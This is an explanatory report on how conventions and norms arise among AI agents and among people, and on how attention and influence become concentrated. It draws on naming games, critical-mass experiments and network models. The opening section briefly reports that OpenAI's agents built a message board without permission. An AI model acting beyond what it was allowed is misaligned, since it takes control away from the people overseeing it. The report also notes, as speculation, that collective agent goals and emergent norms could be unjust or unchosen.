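# How norms form and influence concentrates among interacting AI agents

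## What counts as a norm and as influence among AI agents

AI agents are programs that use artificial intelligence to carry out tasks over several steps with little human direction. When many of them exchange messages, they can come to act alike without any person telling them to. For example, they may settle on one name for a thing, one layout for their messages or one price for a job. A few agents, or the company that runs the feed on which they post, may also gain far more influence than the rest over what the group does. Researchers study both processes in small laboratory games, such as the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name. Since 2026, researchers have also had records from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and from a message board that OpenAI's agents built without permission in July 2026. Most of the vocabulary comes from philosophy and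 the social sciences, which developed it for people, so it needs some care when applied to software.

### Agents, memory and channels

The agents in this report run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. The model itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers make it an agent by adding a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, carries out the actions its output specifies (such as a web search or a message to another agent), feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. An agent is thus an AI system that acts over several steps towards a goal and can send and receive messages.

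The model keeps nothing between calls. It can draw only on its trained parameters and the text in its context window, the limited span of input it can process at once. The harness therefore has to supply any history, which it can do by pasting earlier messages into the prompt, shortening them when they no longer fit, or writing notes to an outside store and fetching them later. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports naming games between language models in which an agent's entire memory of past play was a list of its last five encounters, recording the name it chose, the name its partner chose, whether the two matched, and its score. Experimenters can wipe or rewrite this kind of memory, which they can't do with a human subject, and several of the tests below depend on that. Whoever writes to an agent's memory, or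 decides which notes are fetched, also influences what the agent does next.

A channel is any means by which agents reach one another. A direct message goes to a named recipient. A feed shows posts to many readers, and a ranking rule determines their order. A shared file persists, so an agent can pick up a practice from another agent that it never met and that may no longer be running. In a marketplace, agents affect one another through offers, prices and ratings, often without addressing anyone.

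### Regularity, convention and norm

If every agent in a population signs its messages the same way, an observer who sees only the signatures cannot tell why. The reason matters because it affects what would make the agents sign differently.

The most mundane explanation is a regularity, in which agents act alike because they share a design or a training history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the human example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would keep doing if their neighbours stopped. This is the first explanation to consider for AI agents, since a population often consists of copies of one model. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet, the population always converged on "A". The agents overwhelmingly picked "A" on their first move, with empty memories and before contact with any other agent, so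 the convergence is not evidence of agreement. To test for a regularity, researchers can run an agent alone, or among partners who behave differently, and see whether its behaviour stays the same.

A convention is a behaviour that each member of a group follows because the others do, when another behaviour would have served as well. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions in 1969 as solutions to coordination games. In the simplest such game, two agents each say M or Q, and both gain a point if they match and lose one if they don't. Both saying M is stable, because an agent that switches alone loses points, and both saying Q is stable for the same reason. Neither option is better than the other, so each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a believer who wears a skullcap as a compact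 with God and would wear it whatever others did. Because his behaviour doesn't depend on what he expects of others, he is not following a convention, even if everyone around him wears a skullcap too.

Changing an agent's partners tests whether its practice is a convention. If an agent that has been saying M is placed among agents that say Q and switches after it has had time to notice, others' behaviour was sustaining the practice. Ashery and colleagues found this kind of dependence in their two-name games. In the case they tabulated, agents that matched in their first encounter kept the same name 99.4% of the time, and agents that failed to match changed names 97.3% of the time. However, a shared leaning towards "A" may decide which letter wins, and mutual adjustment may then sustain it. Changing partners shows what sustains a practice now, but starting agents with empty memories is more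 informative about how it arose.

A norm is a shared rule that agents expect one another to follow, usually with some penalty for breaking it. Norms matter most where, unlike in the naming game, an individual's interests conflict with the group's. The standard laboratory case is the public goods game, which *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) used with language model agents. Four agents get 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it puts in. If all four give everything, each ends with 16. If one keeps its tokens while the others give theirs, it ends with 22 and they end with 12. An agent that expects the others to contribute therefore has, if anything, a reason to hold back, whereas in the naming game expecting others to say M is reason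 enough to say M.

On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking a rule. The lost point in the naming game is not a sanction, because it results from the failure to match and the agent would lose it even if nobody minded.

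Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether a norm needs sanctions. Bicchieri writes that norms may not exist without them, but she counts guilt and shame as internal sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to anthropological work on norms that carry no sanctions, and to people who comply when nobody could catch them. Since there is no agreed way to detect anything like guilt in a language model, external sanctions are more usable evidence of norms among AI agents. Researchers can test for a norm by staging a breach and watching whether the other agents complain, refuse to deal with the offender, lower its rating or take something from it. The test requires that observers can distinguish the response from the offence. In a repeated game where the only way to punish a cheat is to cheat back, observers cannot tell from the record of moves which act was the breach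 and which was the penalty.

Muralidharan and colleagues tried to measure the expectations directly. They ran twelve agents for twenty rounds on each of four fairly small models, and after every round privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. In the runs where agents could also talk before deciding, they came to agree more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 tokens to 0.10 for what was typical, but only from 1.01 to 0.32 for what was acceptable. The answers also helped predict later contributions. Pooled over the models, an agent that gave one token less than it called acceptable tended to raise its next contribution by about a fifth of a token.

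These results are hard to interpret because the harness put each agent's answers into its next prompt, and asking the questions raised contributions in all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The question about acceptability also measures something weaker than Bicchieri's normative expectation, which concerns what an agent believes others expect of it. Muralidharan and colleagues warn against reading the answers as direct evidence of anything inside the model. The experiment does establish that equal contributions can occur with different degrees of agreement about the rule, which a count of contributions would miss.

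Much of the technical literature defines a norm differently. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes research on norm emergence as treating a norm as "emerged" once a sufficient fraction of agents follow it. By that standard a convention counts as a norm, and a plain regularity might too. When a paper about AI agents uses the word "norm", it therefore helps to check what happened to agents that broke the rule. For instance, agents on the July 2026 board developed conventions for identifying themselves, message types and replies, but *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) leaves open how they responded to violations.

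Van Duijn and colleagues note that when language model agents converge on a norm, it may be unclear whether the norm arose from their interaction or came from their training data, which includes a great deal about human customs. Older work with simple simulated agents had no close parallel to this problem. Their example is Project Sid, which placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents became farmers, miners and guards and followed collectively adopted rules on taxation, all of which human writing describes at length. Having agents choose among arbitrary options, such as letters, reduces the problem but does not remove it, as their bias toward "A" shows.

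### Attention, influence and control of a channel

Attention is what an agent takes in out of all it could read. (Engineers also use the word for a different thing, a mechanism inside the model that weighs parts of its input against one another.) Across a platform, researchers measure attention by the views, votes or replies that a source receives. Influence is how much one agent's messages change what others believe or do. Control of a channel is the power to decide who may use it, which messages it carries and in what order readers see them.

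Imagine twenty agents that buy office supplies for twenty firms and share a feed. Agent A gets attention by posting a long market review every morning. Nearly all the others open it, but they then order from the same suppliers as before. Agent B seldom posts but has influence. One day it writes to the others directly that a supplier has begun to ship late, and most of them move their orders. The company that operates the feed neither posts nor buys anything, but it controls the ranking and could bury A's reviews tomorrow.

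Attention, influence and control each call for different evidence. Server logs are enough to measure attention. Measuring influence requires a comparison with what the recipients would have done without the message. The cleanest way to make that comparison is to withhold the message from some recipients at random, or to restart the same agents from saved memories and leave it out. Without it, it is easy to see influence where there is none. Agents that run on the same model may all have been about to drop the late supplier anyway, and a post may collect votes because readers already agreed with it. To identify who has control, one checks who has permission to rank, delete, admit and expel. An operator with these permissions has control even when it does not use them.

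The three affect one another. A message that never enters any agent's context window cannot change what anyone does, so influence requires some attention, even if only from one reader who passes the point on. An operator that controls the ranking can direct attention and may gain influence that way. In the example, the operator's reach was limited because B's warning went by direct message, not through the feed.

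### Two measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group shares something, from 0 when everyone has the same amount towards 1 when one holder has everything. To calculate it, take the absolute difference between every pair of holdings, average these over all pairs (each holding paired with itself included), and divide by twice the mean holding. For *n* agents with holdings *x* and mean *m*:

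G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

It works equally well for views, votes or money. Its weakness is that it ignores group size, so a group of two agents and a group of a hundred both score 0 if their members have equal shares.

The effective number of sources addresses that. It starts from influence weights, where an agent's weight is the share of the group's final opinion that traces back to that agent's starting opinion, so that the weights add up to 1. The formula is

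N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Four agents with weights of 0.25 each give squares that sum to 0.25, so N = 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.52 and N is about 1.9, so influence is as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two agents shared it equally. The Gini coefficient of the same weights is 0.45, against a maximum of 0.75 for a group of four. In a large population, the two measures can give very different impressions of concentration. If ten agents out of a thousand hold a tenth of the influence each and the rest hold none, the Gini coefficient is 0.99, which suggests a near-monopoly, while N is 10.

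If each agent starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, and all the estimates have the same error variance, the variance of their weighted average is that error variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. A group with N = 1.9 is thus about as accurate as 1.9 independent agents with equal weights. However, copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, four equally weighted agents are only as accurate as 1.6 independent ones, although the formula still gives N = 4. N measures how evenly influence is spread, not whether the sources share mistakes. If shares of page views are used instead of influence weights, the formula gives the effective number of sources that agents read, not the effective number that influence them.

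### Why study populations

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but a group can have properties that no member shows on its own. Ashery and colleagues checked for this in games where agents chose between two names. On their first move, the agents had no detectable preference for either name. After a couple of encounters had filled their memories, they began to favor one name, and whole populations then settled on it more often than on the other. Testing single agents with empty memories would have missed this bias. Interaction may also weaken a bias that individual agents have.

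The process that produces a harmless shared name can also produce rules about who gets a scarce resource. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge from agents' interactions may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and may create hierarchies that nobody chose. Many inefficient and unpopular norms persist in human societies too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also considers capabilities and goals that a group of agents might have but none of its members has. For example, agents that each lack long-term memory might make up for it together. The paper calls such discussions "necessarily quite speculative", and that caution seems right, particularly for goals.

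Populations of agents are harder to study than single models. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a small difference in one agent's behaviour can change the course of an entire simulation. Researchers therefore have to repeat each experiment many times to tell a tendency from chance. The operator of a live social network cannot rerun it from the start.

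## How conventions arise without a designer, 1969 to 2018

Words seem to mean what they do by convention, yet the first speakers cannot have agreed on their meanings in advance, because they had no language in which to agree. David Lewis addressed this puzzle in *Convention* (1969), arguing that people don't need an agreement to form a convention. If they face the same coordination problem repeatedly, they can settle on a solution because each expects the others to repeat what worked before.

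Lewis built on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone without having agreed on a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Many other places would have worked as well, but the booth stands out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Lewis pointed out that precedent can make an option stand out in the same way. If two people happened to meet at the station last week, both have a reason to go there this week, and each further meeting there gives them more reason to return.

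Lewis's account explains why a convention lasts, but is less able to explain how a large population comes to have one. Among strangers, different pairs will have set different precedents, and nobody can see them all. Lewis's agents also have to reason about one another's reasoning. In the 1990s, economists and computer scientists studied much simpler agents, which follow a fixed rule and know only a little of what has happened before.

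### How random errors favour one convention

The economist Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), considered agents that look at a sample of recent plays, choose the option that would do best against them, and occasionally make a mistake. For example, two agents might each gain 3 points if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Everyone choosing A is stable, and so is everyone choosing B, although B yields fewer points. If a share *p* of the population plays A, an agent can expect 3*p* points from A and 2(1 − *p*) from B, so A is the better reply once more than 40% play it.

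Suppose every agent remembers the last nine plays in the population, and each play has a 1% chance of being an error. If the population is at B, four erroneous A's among the nine plays make A the better reply. The agents then choose A deliberately, and the old B's drop out of memory. If the population is at A, it takes six erroneous B's to make B the better reply. The chance of at least four errors in nine plays is about 1 in 800,000, and the chance of at least six is about 1 in 12 billion. Over a long enough time, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at A, although no agent is trying to bring that about. The gap between the two chances widens as errors become rarer. Young called a state stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the error rate shrinks towards zero, and A is the only such state in this game.

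Errors favour the convention that is harder to upset, which isn't always the one that earns agents more points. If an agent lost 3 points for playing A when its partner played B, A would be the better choice only when more than 62.5% of agents played it. Errors would then favour B, even though everyone would earn more if they all played A. If both options earn the same, as two equally good names do, errors favour neither.

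The theory concerns the very long run. In the example, a population stuck at B would typically go through more than a million plays before enough errors moved it away, and a longer memory would increase that number steeply.

### Designed rules and learned ones

Shoham and Teennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how software agents could reach conventions while a system is running. They had earlier studied "social laws", restrictions that a designer places on what agents may do, like traffic rules. A designer can't always write these in advance, because the designer may not know which agents will join, the system may change, and working out a complete set of rules may take too much computation.

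Shoham and Tennenholtz define a convention as a social law that permits each agent only one action, a broader definition than Lewis's. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 1 point each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, but an agent that defects on a cooperating partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with −3. "Everyone cooperates" counts as a rational convention because it raises each agent's guaranteed payoff from −2 to 1. Each agent would still gain by defecting, so for designed laws Shoham and Tennenholtz assume a central authority that guarantees compliance. An established convention in a coordination game needs no such authority.

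For learned conventions, they proposed a rule called highest cumulative reward. Each agent adds up what each action has earned it over its recent meetings, and switches if another action has earned more than its current one. An agent doesn't need to know the payoffs of the game or observe anyone it hasn't met. They proved that, for a certain class of games, agents following this rule always eventually reach a rational convention.

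They also showed that no rule can make this happen arbitrarily fast. When chance decides who meets whom, some agents wait a long time for their first meeting and learn nothing until then. The number of meetings needed to include all *N* agents grows as *N* log *N*, somewhat faster than the population itself.

### The naming game

The agents described so far choose from a fixed list of options. In the naming game, they invent the options themselves. The AI researcher Luc Steels introduced it in 1995 to study how agents could form a whole vocabulary. As *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes his version, each agent first makes up its own words for objects, and conversations then bring the vocabularies into line. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), reduced the game to a form simple enough to analyse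 mathematically. There is one object to name, and agents keep no score of how well each name has worked. Every agent has an inventory of names, which is empty at the start. At each step, chance picks one agent as the speaker and another as the hearer, and they follow three rules:

1. The speaker says a name picked at random from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its inventory.
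3. If the hearer does know the name, both agents delete all their other names.

Here is one possible run with four agents, showing what each knows after each meeting.

| Meeting | Speaker and hearer | Name said | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | lumo (new) | lumo | lumo | – | – |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | tark (new) | lumo | lumo | tark | tark |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | lumo | lumo | lumo | tark, lumo | tark |
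| 4 | 4 to 1 | tark | lumo, tark | lumo | tark, lumo | tark |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | lumo | lumo | lumo | lumo | tark |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | lumo | lumo | lumo | lumo | tark, lumo |
| 7 | 1 to 4 | lumo | lumo | lumo | lumo | lumo |

After the fourth meeting, three agents know each name. In the fifth, agent 3 knows both and happens to say "lumo". If it had said "tark", agents 1 and 3 would both have dropped "lumo", leaving three agents who knew "tark" and one who knew "lumo".

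In a large population, a name's lead grows gradually. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, give equations for the case in which only two names, A and B, are in use. Let *a* be the share of agents that know only A, *b* the share that know only B, and *c* the share that know both. Subtracting their equation for *b* from their equation for *a* leaves

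d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = *c*(*a* − *b*)

As long as some agents know both names, the name that is ahead pulls further ahead, and a bigger lead grows faster. This happens because agents say and recognise the more common name more often, and each time they recognise a name, they delete the other one. An exact tie could last forever in the equations, but in an actual run some chance meeting breaks it. Chance has the most effect while the lead is small. In simulations, a name that started with a minority of the agents sometimes won, but less often as the population grew.

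When agents invent the names themselves, the names differ only in when they appeared. Which name wins is a matter of chance, but Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels found that early names won more often and that this advantage grew with the size of the population.

A simple proof shows that the population always reaches agreement. Once all the agents know only the same name, the rules allow no further change. From any other state, one agent could happen to speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time, which would produce agreement within 2(*N* − 1) meetings. This sequence is very unlikely, but it is always possible, so the population can't avoid agreement forever.

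Agreement usually comes much sooner than this argument suggests. In simulations, the number of meetings needed grew roughly as *N*^1.5, so a population 100 times as large needs about 1,000 times as many meetings, or 10 times as many per agent. One run with 10,000 agents took about 1.3 million meetings, which is about 260 per agent. At peak memory use, a typical agent holds a number of names proportional to the square root of *N*. Few meetings succeed for most of the run, and then the success rate rises suddenly. In larger populations, this rise takes up a smaller share of the run.

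### Committed minorities

In the two-name equations, the larger camp wins. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied what happens if some agents refuse to change. In their model, everyone starts with B except a committed minority, a share *p* of the population that always says A.

The committed agents keep teaching A to agents that know only B. Those agents then know both names, but most of the agents they meet still say B, and a successful exchange of B makes them forget A. If *p* is small, agents forget A as fast as others learn it, and the population stays mostly with B. As *p* rises, more agents know both names, until the two rates can no longer balance at *p* = 9.79%. About 65% of the population still knows only B just below that point, but B disappears altogether just above it.

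This threshold, the critical mass, is exact only for an infinitely large population. In a finite one, the committed agents eventually win however few they are, because everyone using A is the only state that the population can't leave. But below the threshold, the average time this takes grows exponentially with *N*, so a large population will in practice never switch. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of *N*. In a small group, a minority below the threshold could win through luck.

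The threshold of about 10% depends on the rules of the game. It falls to about 7% when only the hearer updates its inventory after a meeting, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that it also falls when the uncommitted agents are divided among more names. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for naming games in which individuals differ in how committed they are. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014), Thompson, Szymanski and Lim added two adjustable parameters to the game and still found a threshold, with the same contrast between exponential and logarithmic waiting times.

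The lowest figure, 0.3% of the population, comes from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), which simulated meetings of whole groups on a social network recorded among 327 people. With imperfect communication, a single committed agent overturned the convention. This was one illustrative run at one setting, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible.

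*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that estimates of the minority size needed to change a norm range from 3.5% to 40% across empirical and model-based studies. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites a range of 10% to 40%. The lower end comes from simulated naming games, while the 30% and 40% figures come from observational work on gender conventions, including those in corporate leadership. The observational studies are weak evidence for an exact threshold because they could not vary the size of the minority while holding everything else fixed.

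Centola and colleagues also built a model in which ordinary agents follow Young's best-reply rule. An agent says whichever name it has heard most often in its last *M* meetings as a hearer. With *M* = 12, the threshold is about 24%, far above that of the naming game. It is higher because an agent switches only after hearing the new name in at least seven of those twelve meetings, whereas in the naming game it can abandon the old name after hearing the new one only twice. If 10% of agents are committed and all the others still say the old name, an ordinary agent's chance of hearing a majority of new names in twelve meetings is about 1 in 20,000. With 25% committed, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each agent that switches then says the new name to others, which makes them likelier to switch as well.

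Longer memories smooth out such runs of luck and raise the threshold. In simulations, Centola and colleagues found a threshold just above 10% for agents that remembered four meetings and about 40% for agents that remembered a hundred.

### Experiments with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play a naming game online. In each round, two participants saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Each gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. Participants then saw the name their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They didn't know how many people were playing and weren't rewarded for agreement across the whole group.

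The experimenters let anyone meet anyone in some groups and limited each person to four possible partners in others. Those partners were either people nearby in a simple chain or people assigned at random. When anyone could meet anyone, groups of 24 settled on a single name between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 also converged, as did the one group of 96, whose members had entered 120 different names. People with four partners matched more often at first, but then rival names became entrenched in different parts of the network. No name in these groups spread to more than 45% of the participants.

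People might have converged because some names were already popular, so the experimenters repeated some of the games with a fixed list of ten common names, shown to each participant in a different random order, and got the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that the groups played only about 25 to 40 rounds. In simulations of 48 agents, random networks with four partners per agent took about 180 rounds to agree, and chains took more than 1,000. The experiment is therefore good evidence that limited contact delays a shared convention, but it doesn't show whether it prevents one.

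Centola and colleagues used a similar game to test for a critical mass. They placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30, in which any two members could be paired. Players earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, players working for the experimenters began entering an alternative name every round. The other participants could not tell who these players were.

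In the five groups where committed players made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, committed minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the ordinary participants, and a minority of 31% won over all of them. In one pair of groups, one more committed player made the difference between failure and success.

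The researchers estimated the memory length in their model from earlier experiments on the same website before they ran these groups, so the close match with the predicted 24% is more impressive than if they had fitted the model afterwards. But ten groups can't fix a threshold precisely. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and for games this short the model gives a range of 20% to 30%. The participants had also used the old name for only a few minutes and had no attachment to it. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, still described a lack of experimental data as a major obstacle to predicting when societies will tip.

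### What the models leave out

The naming game leaves out most of what words mean. Its names are interchangeable labels, no name can stand for two objects, and both agents always know whether they have understood each other. These simplifications help isolate coordination, but real alternatives usually differ in quality or familiarity. When Centola and colleagues gave the new option twice the payoff of the old one in their simulations, a committed minority of less than 10% was enough to overturn the old convention. When the old option had twice the payoff, a committed minority could still overturn it but had to be larger. Language models playing the naming game can also come to favour particular letters, so names are not always interchangeable for them.

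The basic models treat partners as equals too. Any agent is as likely as any other to speak, and a hearer gives every speaker's words the same weight. The simplest theory of critical mass deliberately considers ordinary individuals whose only advantage is that they don't give up. A committed agent with a large audience, or one that could choose whom to talk to, might need far fewer allies. Agents in these models also can't punish one another for using the wrong name, whereas Robert Axelrod's 1986 norms game allows punishment.

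Memory is the most awkward simplification because the threshold depends so heavily on it. An agent in the naming game can hold any number of names, but forgets all but one after a single success. An agent in the best-reply model counts its last twelve observations exactly and ignores everything earlier. Both models fit people's choices fairly well. Centola and Baronchelli found that 95% of choices were consistent with the naming game, and Centola and colleagues correctly predicted about 80% with the best-reply model. The first test was easier to pass, since it counted any name in the participant's hypothetical inventory as consistent. But the threshold is about 10% in the naming game and about 24% in the best-reply model, so a good fit to individual choices doesn't establish how large a minority has to be.

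People also have habits that neither model includes. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports a 2021 experiment in which 148 people, in small groups, repeatedly chose between two options after seeing how many others had picked each one in the previous round. Models without a tendency to repeat one's last choice, or to join an option that was gaining support, produced unrealistic patterns of individual decisions. Repeating one's last choice would tend to protect an established convention, while following trends could speed up its collapse once people began to leave it.

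## How attention and influence become unequal, 1971 to 2010

The simplest naming games treat all agents as equals. But on a platform with thousands of posts a day, no agent can read everything, so some agents reach many readers and others almost none. Researchers in several fields have worked out how this inequality arises and when it lets a few agents decide what a whole group believes.

The computer scientist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, traced the problem to a shortage of attention. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", as Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes from his essay. Most of the burden therefore falls on recipients. Sending a report to a thousand people may cost little more than sending it to one, but each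 of the thousand has to spend time reading it.

Attention can be scarce and still be divided fairly evenly, depending on how readers choose what to read. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes one post a day and can read only ten. The average post then has ten readers. If the agents pick posts at random, about three-quarters of the posts get between 7 and 13 readers. If they all pick the same ten posts, those ten get 1,000 readers each and the other 990 get none.

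### Preferential attachment

Readers who can't judge everything often go by what others have chosen. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, built this tendency into a mathematical model of "cumulative advantage" in 1976. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that Price's model already contained the key part of a more famous one, which two physicists published in 1999. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, called the mechanism preferential attachment. Applied to agents, their model works as follows:

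1. The network starts with a few agents.
2. At each step, one new agent joins and forms links to *m* of the agents already there.
3. The newcomer's chance of choosing a particular agent is proportional to the number of links that agent already has.

For example, suppose one agent has links to three others, which have no other links. The agents' link counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. A newcomer that forms one link chooses the central agent with probability 3/6 and each of the others with probability 1/6. If it chooses one of the others, that agent has two links out of a new total count of 8, and its chance of attracting the next newcomer rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

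After *t* steps, the network has about *mt* links. Each link adds to the counts of two agents, so all the counts together add up to about 2*mt*. An agent with *k* links therefore gains an average of *k*/2*t* links per step. It follows that an agent that joined at step *s* can expect to have

*k* = *m*√(*t*/*s*)

links at step *t*. If each newcomer forms five links, then after 10,000 steps an agent that joined at step 100 has about 50 links, and one that joined at step 2,500 has about 10. The agents are otherwise identical, so the older one leads only because it has been collecting links for longer.

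The formula also gives the share of agents with *k* links, which is 2*m*²/*k*³ in a large network. With *m* = 5, about 1% of agents have more than 50 links and about 1 in 10,000 have more than 500. Such agents are called hubs. If newcomers instead chose among existing agents at random, fewer than 1 in 4,000 agents would have more than 50 links, and practically none would ever have 500.

Barabási and Albert checked that the model needs both growth and preference. Without preference, very large hubs disappeared, and without growth, the same agents kept adding links until every agent was linked to every other. In their simulations, only preference strictly proportional to existing links produced the same distribution.

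They found similar distributions among web pages, film actors and scientific citations, although the inequality was steeper in some than in others. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* observes that researchers often take such a distribution as evidence of preferential attachment. That inference is weak, because a snapshot of a network can't show whether a few web pages have many links through preferential attachment or simply because they are much better than the rest.

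### The artificial music market

One way to distinguish them would be to rerun history and see whether the same products won again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

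The website assigned visitors at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while people in the worlds also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with all its counts at zero, so the experiment repeated the same process eight times.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these results:

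| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor to one of the worlds listened to its most downloaded song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that the visitor listened to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient of downloads in the independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |

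Downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group, and sorting the list by popularity made them even more unequal. But the second experiment can't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of position, because the most popular song was also the first one people saw.

Visible counts also made the winners harder to predict. On average, a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The average difference between worlds was about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

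The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but many other outcomes were possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), Watts wrote that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of the 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

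The counts seem to have worked mainly by changing which songs people listened to. In the first experiment, people downloaded about 30% of the songs they played in the eight worlds and 29% in the independent group. In the second, the figures were 40% and 38%. The gaps would probably be larger if the counts had strongly changed people's opinions of songs they had already heard. But these are overall averages, so they could hide changes for individual songs. MIT News reported that a later reanalysis at the MIT Media Lab found a clear indicator of song quality in the same data, which suggests that success was less arbitrary than the differences between worlds imply.

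Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality in the two new worlds was similar, but the outcomes appeared less unpredictable. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which Salganik and Watts suspect kept good songs from going unnoticed. With only two worlds, this is weak evidence, but it fits Simon's argument, since people with more attention have less need to rely on others' choices. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) later adapted the experiment to AI agents choosing research papers.

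### How averaging turns attention into influence

Download counts don't show how one person's opinion affects the opinion of a whole group. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this in 1974. Each agent starts with an opinion, expressed as a number, such as an estimate of a price. In every round, it replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the agents it listens to, which can include its own. In symbols, agent *i*'s next opinion is

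xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

Consider a star, in which one hub exchanges opinions with many outer agents that never hear from one another. Each outer agent puts a weight of 0.5 on the hub and 0.5 on itself. The hub puts 0.1 on the outer agents together and 0.9 on itself. If the hub starts at 100 and every outer agent starts at 0, their opinions change as follows:

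| Round | Hub | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 86 | 70 |
| 3 | 84.4 | 78 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
| Eventually | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The hub's influence weight is therefore about 0.83. It is possible to calculate this without running the rounds. An agent's influence weight equals the sum of its listeners' influence weights, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives to the agent. If the hub's influence weight is *h*, the outer agents share the remaining 1 − *h*, so

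*h* = 0.9*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*)

which gives *h* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The number of outer agents doesn't appear in the calculation. With 100 of them, each has an influence weight of about 0.0017, and the effective number of sources is about 1.4. Adding another thousand would barely change it.

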